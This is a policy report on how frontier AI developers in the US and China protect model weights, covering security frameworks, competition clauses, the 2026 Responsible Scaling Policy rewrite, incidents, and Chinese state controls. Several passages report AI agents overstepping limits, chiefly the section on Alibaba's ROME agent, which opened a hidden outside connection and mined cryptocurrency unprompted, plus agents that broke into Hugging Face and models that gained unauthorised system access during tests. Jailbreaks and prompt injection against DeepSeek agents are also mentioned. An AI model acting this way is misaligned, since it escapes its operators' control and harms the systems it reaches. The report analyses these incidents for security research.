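The rating shows how much freedom companies keep for themselves. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, but it is unclear who decides. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues note that in other high-risk industries such arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They are therefore most useful to companies in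 a race, but most of these companies have not promised them.

An audit could test the defences themselves. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government what AI security most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. As the paper discloses, three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such assessments and could profit from the advice. The ranking still suggests that the field lacks an agreed way for outsiders to check a developer's security.

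Anthropic's arrangements are a partial substitute. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic must also get an outside review of its risk report if its models have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete text, and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. This review would check the company's reasoning, but reading a report on defences does not test them as an attempted break-in would, and the requirement does not apply until a model crosses the threshold.

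### Promises that depend on what rivals do

All three developers have written competition into their frameworks.

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, including security controls. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

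Suppose OpenAI protects a model at SL3 and confirms that a rival holds an equally dangerous model at SL1. If it met the other conditions, OpenAI could drop to SL2 but not to SL1. A third developer with the same clause could also drop to SL2, but neither of these two could then go lower by citing the other. The clause therefore prevents a complete race to the bottom, but the rival's weak security would still have led the other two developers to lower their protection by one level each.

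Anyone with an account can test a model's safeguards by sending it harmful requests, but OpenAI could hardly confirm a rival's security level without the rival's cooperation or a leak. If OpenAI follows the clause as written, it is therefore more likely to weaken its safeguards than its protection against theft.

Google DeepMind's clause sets no such conditions. The company says that its protections will reduce risk for society only if all relevant developers provide similar ones, and that its adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same. This is partly right, since a thief who wants a certain capability can take it from whichever developer guards it worst. But the clause leaves Google DeepMind free to decide how much weaker its rivals' protections must be before it changes its plans.

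Anthropic's 2026 policy approaches the problem from the other direction and lists the situations in which it will delay. It applies them only to "highly capable" models, those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
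- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level, or close to it, can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until it matches them.
- If a single competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor has weak protection, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. The second promise requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so it does not apply if even one has poor security or keeps its security secret. The policy makes no exception for foreign competitors. A Chinese developer close to the frontier could therefore affect what Anthropic has committed to do, even if every American developer had excellent security.

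Theft could also end the first promise, Anthropic's commitment to delay. If a rival stole the leading model, Anthropic would no longer have a significant lead, so the commitment would lapse just as the danger grew. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but this is a statement of intent rather than a commitment.

Under the third item, rivalry can raise standards, because a developer that shows it has found a cheap and effective defence puts pressure on Anthropic to copy it. Stelling and colleagues expect public comparisons to have a similar effect, because a commitment by one company weakens another's claim that the same commitment is impractical. They also warn that if companies measure risk against their competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much developers can see of each other's practices,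 and in security they can see very little.

Anthropic's recommendations also tie the required level of security to rivalry between states. Anthropic would base the level on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, and developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. An agreement that included the most capable states could therefore reduce the protection developers need.

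### The 2025 exception for insiders

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its public log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

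The size of the change depends on who counts as sophisticated. Anthropic's definition includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, the definition could cover many engineers, and perhaps employees of the companies that house the machines. RAND lists insiders with real access among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so the ASL-3 promise falls short of SL3 in this respect.

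Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological and chemical threat it was guarding against involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompt technique that defeats the safeguards generally, than from theft. Second, it argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, so excluding them hardly changed the risk. For AI that automates research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on stolen weights.

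The first argument may well be right about likelihood, but theft would be harder to reverse than a jailbreak. A developer can repair its safeguards after a jailbreak, while stolen weights stay available once someone posts them online. The second argument has a larger weakness. An outsider who takes over an engineer's account has the same access as the engineer, so there may be many possible attackers even if few people have access.

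Rivalry is a plausible explanation for the change, but not an established one. Anthropic had to meet the standard to release Claude Opus 4 under its own policy, and waiting would have lost it time against competitors. It may therefore have weakened the standard because it could not meet the earlier version in time. However, Anthropic did not mention competitors in its stated reasons, and no public evidence shows that it would have failed the earlier standard. The change does show that a developer under pressure to release can meet its standard by changing who counts as an attacker.

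### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The old version publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had promised to wait if its security was not ready for the next level of capability. The new version removed that general promise and kept the narrower ones about competitors.

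Anthropic's is the clearest of these cases, because the company gives competition as its reason for dropping the pledge. It argues that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the pledge before any particular rival had forced it to.

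The older policy already let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate. The rewrite turned this exception into the normal arrangement, so Anthropic is now bound to delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals behave well.

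Anthropic also gave other reasons for the rewrite. It points out that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, whereas by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long series of actions on their own. It also found that listing specific controls for future capabilities was too rigid. These reasons explain why Anthropic wanted a more flexible text, but such a text could have kept the promise to pause.

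The burden of keeping the old pledge may also have played a part. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states once AI dramatically accelerated AI research. Because isolated networks were a year or two away, keeping the pledge might have forced the company to stop at that point. This explanation is compatible with the one about competition, since a long pause would hurt a company far less if it had no close rivals.

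In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

That criticism is harsh but largely right about pausing, though it undervalues the new disclosure duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It can still justify going ahead by arguing that other developers' models make its own contribution to the danger small, but it must then explain how it compares with them and what it did to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, must both approve the report.

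In July 2026, Anthropic made a smaller change that gave up some internal openness for security. It used to share the complete reports with all regular-clearance staff. It now guarantees that at least 200 employees will get the complete version, and gives the other regular-clearance staff a lightly edited one. Anthropic said some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter limits on access, especially as the company grew. Fewer people can now leak the most sensitive details or notice if the published report is misleading.

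### Leaks and unauthorised access

The known security failures at these companies mostly involved ordinary mistakes and suppliers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several from earlier reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident Anthropic disclosed in one of its reports.

| Date | What happened | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
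| 2023 | A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system | The hacker obtained private information about OpenAI's technology |
| March 2026 | Anthropic misconfigured its content management system | Information about its model Mythos Preview became public earlier than planned |
| March 2026 | Anthropic exposed the source code of its application Claude Code by mistake | The code became public |
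| April 2026 | Anthropic learned that contractors had used its models without permission, including Mythos Preview | Anthropic closed the route the same day; nobody took weights or customer data |

In the April case, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. This access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the same model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release. The two accounts may describe the same breach.

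Once the company closed the route, the contractors could no longer run the model. If they had copied the weights, the company's 90 minutes of quick work would have made no difference. But for two weeks they had a highly capable model without some of its safeguards, which is what a weight thief would want, and they had not needed to steal a file. This supports Anthropic's view that theft is not the only way to reach an unguarded model. It also makes a narrow view of insiders harder to defend, because the company's own suppliers had let these people in.

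The incidents are weak evidence of how well the companies would withstand an attack by a state. A misconfigured website or a leaked key is the kind of error that SL1 and SL2 should prevent. A company that keeps its weights on separate systems can make such errors and still guard the weights well. But a foreign intelligence service would try the easy routes first, and the tip in April came from outside the company, several weeks late.

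The incidents also show little about rivalry. Companies that aren't in a race misconfigure servers too, and nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI has more such incidents than other software companies of their size. Rivalry could still have contributed, because haste makes mistakes more likely and contractors may help a developer move faster.

### The pauses of August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI accepted delays to improve its security. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that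 did not meet new security requirements, which included stronger protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments, and limits on the networks and tools the model could reach.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was holding back its largest planned run. Engineers had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

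OpenAI attributed its new measures to Astra's capability and the July break-in at Hugging Face, not to a competitor. OpenAI's own agents had probably carried out the break-in. According to Axios, the company stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the measures as planned, but the evidence about Astra came separately and would have called for a response under the framework anyway. The break-in probably also gave OpenAI a stronger commercial reason to act, since a second public failure would have hurt it more with customers and governments.

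OpenAI accepted a delay to its most advanced model without waiting for anyone else to do the same, which suggests that competition does not always prevail. It limited the disruption by continuing work that met the requirements and moving safety research to the new systems first. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, and AFP reported that the release of Astra began on 3 September.

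Only some of the new measures protect the model from theft. Encrypting the weights and giving fewer people and programs standing access do so directly. Isolating networks also helps, because blocking a connection that a model could use to reach the internet stops a thief from sending the weights out through it. But software that monitors a model's reasoning for misbehaviour would not detect a bribed engineer copying a file. OpenAI mainly wanted to keep its models from attacking others, and better protection against theft was partly a by-product.

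Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer, for a similar reason. On 30 July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Two close competitors were slowing parts of their work at about the same time, so each stood to lose less ground to the other, although each was dealing with its own incident.

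These pauses are weaker evidence about protection against states, because they lasted weeks and followed incidents that had already publicly embarrassed the companies. Reaching SL4 or SL5 would require a far longer commitment, and a developer would have to make it before any theft had been detected.

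## What is publicly known about Chinese companies' own security

Chinese developers have published far less about their security than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, seven experts graded nine AI companies. The nine included the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, none of which had a public safety framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The French developer Mistral, which received the lowest grade, did not have one either.

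A framework would only have shown what a company promised to do. The Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The public evidence on Chinese developers is mostly voluntary commitments, general cybersecurity rules, a few incidents, and press reports about where they train their models.

### Three separate problems

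Discussions of Chinese AI often confuse three problems called "security", though a company can have any one of them without the others. A model may have weak safeguards and help with harmful requests. It may put its users at risk by leaking their data or letting an outsider manipulate it. Or its developer may protect the weights so badly that a thief could copy them.

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, is mainly about the first two problems. It covers seven Chinese developers and warns that their systems can already contribute to cyberattacks. It also repeats a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. This endangers people who use those agents, because an attacker can hide instructions in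 a web page or email the agent reads. The finding doesn't show who could copy DeepSeek's unreleased weights. None of the report's six recommendations concerns theft from Chinese developers.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company's *anquan* team may filter a chatbot's answers, guard its servers, or both. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and similar controls. These are safeguards, so the staff count does not measure how many people protect Z.ai's weights.

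The index grades also don't show how well these companies protect their model weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek an F. The panel based these grades on matters such as dangerous-capability tests, whistleblower protection and benchmark results.

### What is known about each company

The table lists what is known about seven leading developers. It includes the voluntary international commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a separate set of voluntary commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and an industry alliance expanded in July 2025. Where an entry is "Unknown", the company may still have published the information somewhere, for example in Chinese-language filings or contracts.

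| Developer | Closed weights | Security-related commitments | Outside assessment | Known incidents | Where models run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Some, such as Qwen3-Max (2025); many other Qwen models are open | Chinese | Future of Life Institute: D-; CNAS | An agent acted without permission | Its own cloud; reportedly some training in South-East Asia |
| ByteDance | Its main Doubao models | Unknown | Not among the companies either group assessed | An intern sabotaged a training project in 2024 | Reportedly some training in South-East Asia |
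| DeepSeek | None known; R1 is open | Chinese | Future of Life Institute: F; CNAS | A database open to the internet in January 2025 | Reportedly trains in China |
| Moonshot | Unknown; Kimi K2.5 is open | Unknown | CNAS | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Unknown; GLM-5 is open | Seoul and Chinese | Future of Life Institute: D-; CNAS | Unknown | GLM-5 can run on Huawei chips; locations unknown |
| MiniMax | Its Hailuo video models; its main text models are open | Seoul | CNAS | Unknown | Unknown |
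| Tencent | Some, such as Hunyuan T1 (2025) | Chinese | CNAS | Unknown | Reportedly uses chips in Japan |

Neither outside assessment examined how well a company protects its weights.

ByteDance is the most important omission from both the index and the seven developers that CNAS examined, because it keeps its main models closed and so has finished weights that are worth stealing. CNAS writes that every system in a round of Chinese releases in early 2026, including ByteDance's, had open weights. That is doubtful for Doubao 2.0, because ByteDance normally sells access to its flagship models without publishing the weights.

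DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download the weights of their best-known models for free, so no one needs to steal them. The companies still have unreleased models and know-how to protect.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have more security staff than the younger companies, since they have defended large consumer and cloud businesses for years. But a company with a strong security department can still have a poorly protected research cluster, especially if researchers run the cluster themselves and want as few restrictions as possible.

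### What the companies have promised about theft

The Seoul commitments are the most specific on this subject. Signatories promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. They also promise a safety framework that includes robust security controls for unreleased weights. Zhipu was one of the original 16 signatories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai, another Chinese developer, joined in February 2025.

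Z.ai has therefore promised to protect its weights against both outsiders and insiders. It has not said which attackers it aims to stop, what measures it uses or who checks them. Signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had not published one. Mistral signed at the same time and has not published one either.

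The Chinese commitments are broader and vaguer. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, says they cover risk-management teams, model testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research. It lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts 17 companies that signed, including DeepSeek, and finds the text very similar to the Seoul commitments.

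The similarity is weaker on theft. In the security clauses of the later, expanded version, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, companies promise to encrypt operational data, control access to it, detect attempts to poison training data, run regular penetration tests, and monitor the software and hardware that their AI systems run on. Most of this would also make weights harder to steal. A penetration test, in which hired hackers look for a way in, could find a route to the weights as easily as to customer data. But the quoted clauses mention neither weights nor insiders, so a company could keep all of these promises while letting hundreds of employees copy an unreleased model.

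The expanded version came out at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, it added promises on international cooperation and preventing frontier AI risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-backed research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice. Published test results would be much better evidence of the companies' security than the signatures, if the tests covered their servers as well as their chatbots' answers.

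China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not fill this gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as mainly a coalition that represents China abroad. It imposes no binding requirements on developers and does not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Several members, including CAICT, do run tests, for instance of whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues note that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Even a very good test of this kind would measure a model's safeguards rather than the company's own security.

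The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI released in 2025, is more technical. It breaks each risk down into the environment where a model runs, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. A developer could analyse the theft of its weights in this way, starting with who might want them. None of the seven companies is required to follow the framework. A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), reports tests of what models can do, including cyberattacks and self-replication.

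Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another machine, comes closest to theft, because a limit on outgoing data would slow both a human thief and a model sending out its own weights. But a laboratory test of whether a model can copy itself does not show whether Alibaba or ByteDance has such a limit.

In its survey answers, Z.ai says it can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and has rehearsed doing so. It also says it has staff on duty around the clock and emergency contacts at government agencies. Constant staffing might help the company notice an intrusion sooner, and all these arrangements would help if a model misbehaved, but they would not recover stolen weights.

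### What Chinese rules require

These companies are legally required to protect their servers, even if they publish no security policies. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires anyone who operates a computer network in China to follow a general grading system, the Multi-Level Protection Scheme. The operator grades each of its systems from 1 to 5 according to how seriously damage to it would harm citizens, public order or national security. The operator must register any system at level 2 or above with the police, and a level 3 system needs an outside assessment every year.

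The technical standard for the scheme, GB/T 22239-2019, matches each level to a type of attacker, much as RAND does. A level 1 system should withstand individuals with very few resources, level 2 small outside groups, level 3 organised outside groups with considerable resources, and level 4 hostile organisations at the level of a state. Among many other things, a level 3 system needs two-factor login, activity logs and encrypted storage for important data. Its operator must also remove people's access promptly when they leave and have new staff sign confidentiality agreements.

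The numbers on the two scales are not interchangeable. Level 3 of the Chinese standard describes attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3, except that they are outsiders. Many of the level 3 measures look more like SL2 than SL3, which adds protections designed specifically for model weights. The Chinese standard predates today's chatbots and has no separate category for model weights, although a company could treat them as important data.

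The scheme may also direct protection to the wrong systems. A chatbot with millions of users could receive a high grade because its failure would disrupt public life. The cluster that trains the next model has no public users, so the company might give it a lower grade even though the cluster holds the most valuable file. Outsiders cannot easily check the grades, because the company files them with the police and does not have to publish them.

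Rules specifically for generative AI add only a little. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, mostly covers training data and model outputs, including a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers. It also calls for providers to separate the systems that train models from those that serve users, audit their code regularly, and back up their models. Separating the systems defends against theft, since someone who breaks into the chatbot should not then be able to reach an unreleased model. Backups help a company recover from sabotage, but every extra copy of the weights also needs guarding.

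The Future of Life Institute summarised China's AI rules for its panel. Under "risk treatment", which includes control over access to models, the summary lists a voluntary risk-management standard and government guidance, but no binding national or local rule. Elsewhere it lists local rules on high-risk AI. Shanghai requires a compliance review of high-risk products, and Shenzhen requires an assessment in advance. These rules might apply to MiniMax, based in Shanghai, and Tencent, based in Shenzhen, but the summary doesn't describe either one as a rule about theft.

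### Incidents at Chinese developers

The best-documented failure is a DeepSeek database that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found open to the internet in January 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model had just become famous, so Wiz examined the company's defences from outside. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, then checked for unusual open ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Within minutes they found the database, which required no password and let any visitor run commands on it from a web browser.

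One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys for accessing services, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and the folder structure of its servers. Anyone who found the database would have had full control over it. Wiz also warned that, depending on the server's configuration, an attacker might have been able to read passwords and other files stored on it. Its researchers did not test this, for ethical reasons. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after they reported it.

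Wiz did not report finding any model weights. The public evidence therefore points to a serious leak of user data and credentials, and a possible route further into DeepSeek's systems, but not to a theft of weights. R1's weights were free to download, so unreleased models and training code would have been more valuable to a thief, but nobody has shown that an intruder could have accessed them.

It is also uncertain whether anyone misused the database. CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse, but noted that a standard scan could find the database, so others may have found it before Wiz did. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) mentions an earlier large-scale attack on DeepSeek, about a week after its launch, but gives no details connecting the attack to model weights. It also counts two exposed databases, while Wiz describes one database at two addresses.

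The mistake was elementary. A password on the database would have stopped casual visitors, and even SL1 includes basic access controls. The incident is evidence of poor security at DeepSeek in early 2025, when the company was growing extremely fast, but it is much weaker evidence of how DeepSeek protects its models today. Anthropic's misconfigured website and accidentally published source code in March 2026 were also ordinary mistakes, so one incident of this kind is weak evidence that Chinese developers have worse security than American ones.

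ByteDance's known security incident involved an intern. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed him two months earlier for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. It denied that he had affected its commercial products or its large language models, and said press accounts had exaggerated the damage. ByteDance later sued him for 8 million yuan, roughly $1.1 million.

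A junior member of ByteDance's staff had enough access to do lasting harm, which the SL3 rules on insiders are meant to prevent. ByteDance identified him and took him to court, so it evidently had logs or other evidence. However, someone who can disrupt a training run cannot necessarily copy its results, and the case does not show how many people could read the weights of ByteDance's main models.

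The Future of Life Institute records an incident of "agentic behaviors without permission" at Alibaba, and adds that some of its reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. The description fits an episode in a paper that Alibaba researchers published around the end of 2025 about ROME, an AI agent they had trained. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the activity.

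This incident is one of the few public examples of a Chinese developer's monitoring at work. The firewall flagged suspicious traffic from training servers, and it might have done the same if a person had been stealing weights. But the agent was still able to open the connection. A cluster at SL4 should have had a hardware limit on how fast data could leave it. The paper reports no theft of weights.

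### Training on foreign servers

American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers have responded partly by renting such chips abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres in South-East Asia. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China before the controls tightened. In December the newspaper reported that Tencent was using advanced Nvidia chips in Japan through a local data-centre company.

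In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and bring it back to China. The company avoided sending a huge amount of data over the internet, but anyone who stole or copied the drives on the way could have obtained the data.

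Training a model abroad exposes more than running a finished one does. During training, the rented machines hold the current weights, the code and at least part of the data, so a thief could take algorithmic insights along with the model. To serve customers, a company only has to put the finished weights and the software that runs them on the foreign servers, although users' conversations also pass through those servers. If the weights are already public, serving the model abroad adds no risk that someone will steal them.

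The owner of the building controls the doors, the power and often the network. Its technicians may be able to reach the machines, and the developer did not choose their employer for its ability to keep secrets. Limiting outgoing network traffic does little to stop someone with physical access from copying a model. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. Copying an unreleased model of that size through a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take 17 days, but the model would fit on a single portable drive.

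The host country's government could also order the data-centre company to cooperate. RAND considers this kind of state pressure especially hard to withstand. A Chinese company in Japan or Malaysia faces this risk from a government that may have close ties with the United States, as well as the risk of spying by the United States itself. An American developer that trains in an American data centre does not face the same combination of risks.

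Encryption can reduce the exposure. Encrypted drives protect weights while they are being carried or stored, and some recent chips can keep data encrypted even while processing it. Users of these chips rely on the manufacturer to confirm that the chip is genuine and correctly configured. A Chinese developer worried about American intelligence may not want to rely on an American manufacturer for this. It is unknown whether Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent uses such protections abroad.

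CNAS notes that GLM-5 is compatible with Huawei chips, so a developer can run a model like it in China without renting chips from a foreign host. This removes the exposure to foreign hosts but leaves the ordinary risks from hackers and employees. Where domestic chips are too scarce or too slow for training, the export controls still give developers a reason to rent chips abroad, accepting weaker physical control over their models in return for speed.

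### Why silence is weak evidence

The lack of a published security policy is weak evidence that a Chinese developer has poor security, because even a well-protected company in China has little reason to publish one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautioned that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. Z.ai says that it would notify a regulator, without a public statement, if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. A Chinese company may also have filed a detailed security assessment with the police that is not available to the public.

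Western developers have also had more encouragement to document their security. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining which attackers their security is meant to stop. Some of the difference in disclosure therefore comes from the law and need not reflect a difference in protection.

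Suppose an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have strong or weak protection. If 90% of well-protected developers in that country publish a policy and 40% of poorly protected ones do, the lack of a published policy should lower the observer's estimate of the chance of strong protection from 50% to about 14%. If the figures are 20% and 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the situation in China.

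The short list of known incidents is similarly poor evidence of how secure these companies are, because successful thefts often stay secret and foreign researchers who scan for open databases can see only systems exposed to the internet. No theft from Moonshot or MiniMax is publicly known, but that is as uninformative about their security as the lack of a published policy.

None of this is evidence that Chinese developers protect their models well. Their silence does not prove that their security is weak, but there are no grounds for assuming it reaches SL3, and the few known incidents include an unprotected database and an intern who sabotaged a training project. It is reasonable to be more uncertain about these companies' security than about Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although the actual defences of those two are also largely unverified.

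An independent break-in test would show much more about a company's security than another policy document. The testers would need permission to try to steal unreleased weights, both from outside and with an ordinary employee's account, and would have to report how far they got. It would also help to know how many people can read the raw weights, how many copies exist, how fast data can leave the cluster, and how quickly the company removes access when someone resigns. A developer could give these figures to a trusted auditor without publishing details of its defences. For models trained abroad, the auditor would also need to know who can enter the data centre and whether the host can read the machines' memory.

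Existing Chinese records could show part of how a company protects its model weights. If a company disclosed the protection level of its training cluster and the date of its last assessment, outsiders would at least know whether it had applied the national scheme to the systems that hold the weights. A certificate for the public chatbot alone would not show this. CAICT could also include the systems that hold the weights in its planned tests of signatories.

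## How the Chinese state controls models and the people who build them

The Chinese government uses several measures to keep AI technology in the country. Officials decide whether some AI researchers may travel abroad. They have also reversed the sale of an AI company to an American buyer and drafted export rules for the most capable models. These measures make it harder to transfer technology openly or to leave the country with it, but they do not make servers harder to break into. Some are official and public, while others are known only from press reports with unnamed sources.

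### Travel by researchers and their families

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not formally banned such trips. In May 2026 a Bloomberg story carried by the Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Before then, some engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

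China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies. Extending the restrictions to private firms is unusual, and so is choosing people by their assessed importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. Choosing people individually makes sense for protecting algorithmic insights, since a mid-level engineer may know more about a training method than a vice-president. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and neither the companies nor the responsible ministry commented. The number of people affected is unknown.

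In September, China reportedly extended its travel controls to the families of some AI specialists. Their spouses and children now need permission even for a short trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Antipov (2026) in *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи*. Officials had notified several families, but it was unclear whether the requirement covered the families of everyone already on the list. Officials may have included relatives because a researcher whose family stays in China has a strong reason to come back.

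New exit and entry rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September and allow the government to restrict travel in some cases that affect industrial or technological security. Antipov notes that the published rules do not describe families of AI specialists as a separate category. Reports that the government has restricted travel by AI staff and their relatives rely on unnamed sources.

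### The reversed sale of Manus

A foreign company can also obtain know-how by buying the firm that has it. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, for about $2 billion. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), the Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then led a security review. In April 2026 the commission ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

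The order is the strongest evidence of how far the government will go before any new export rules take effect. It shows that moving a company's headquarters to Singapore does not put its technology beyond Beijing's reach. How much know-how the order recovered is less clear. The parties can return shares and money, but if Meta's engineers studied Manus's code in the four months before the order, they would still remember what they learned.

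In early June the Chinese authorities tightened control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws.

### The talks of mid-2026

By the summer, officials were discussing limits on the models themselves. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published on 8 July, reports that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies over the previous month. Three people familiar with the talks said the meetings covered possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the talks covered both closed and more open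 models, and that the limits might apply only to future models.

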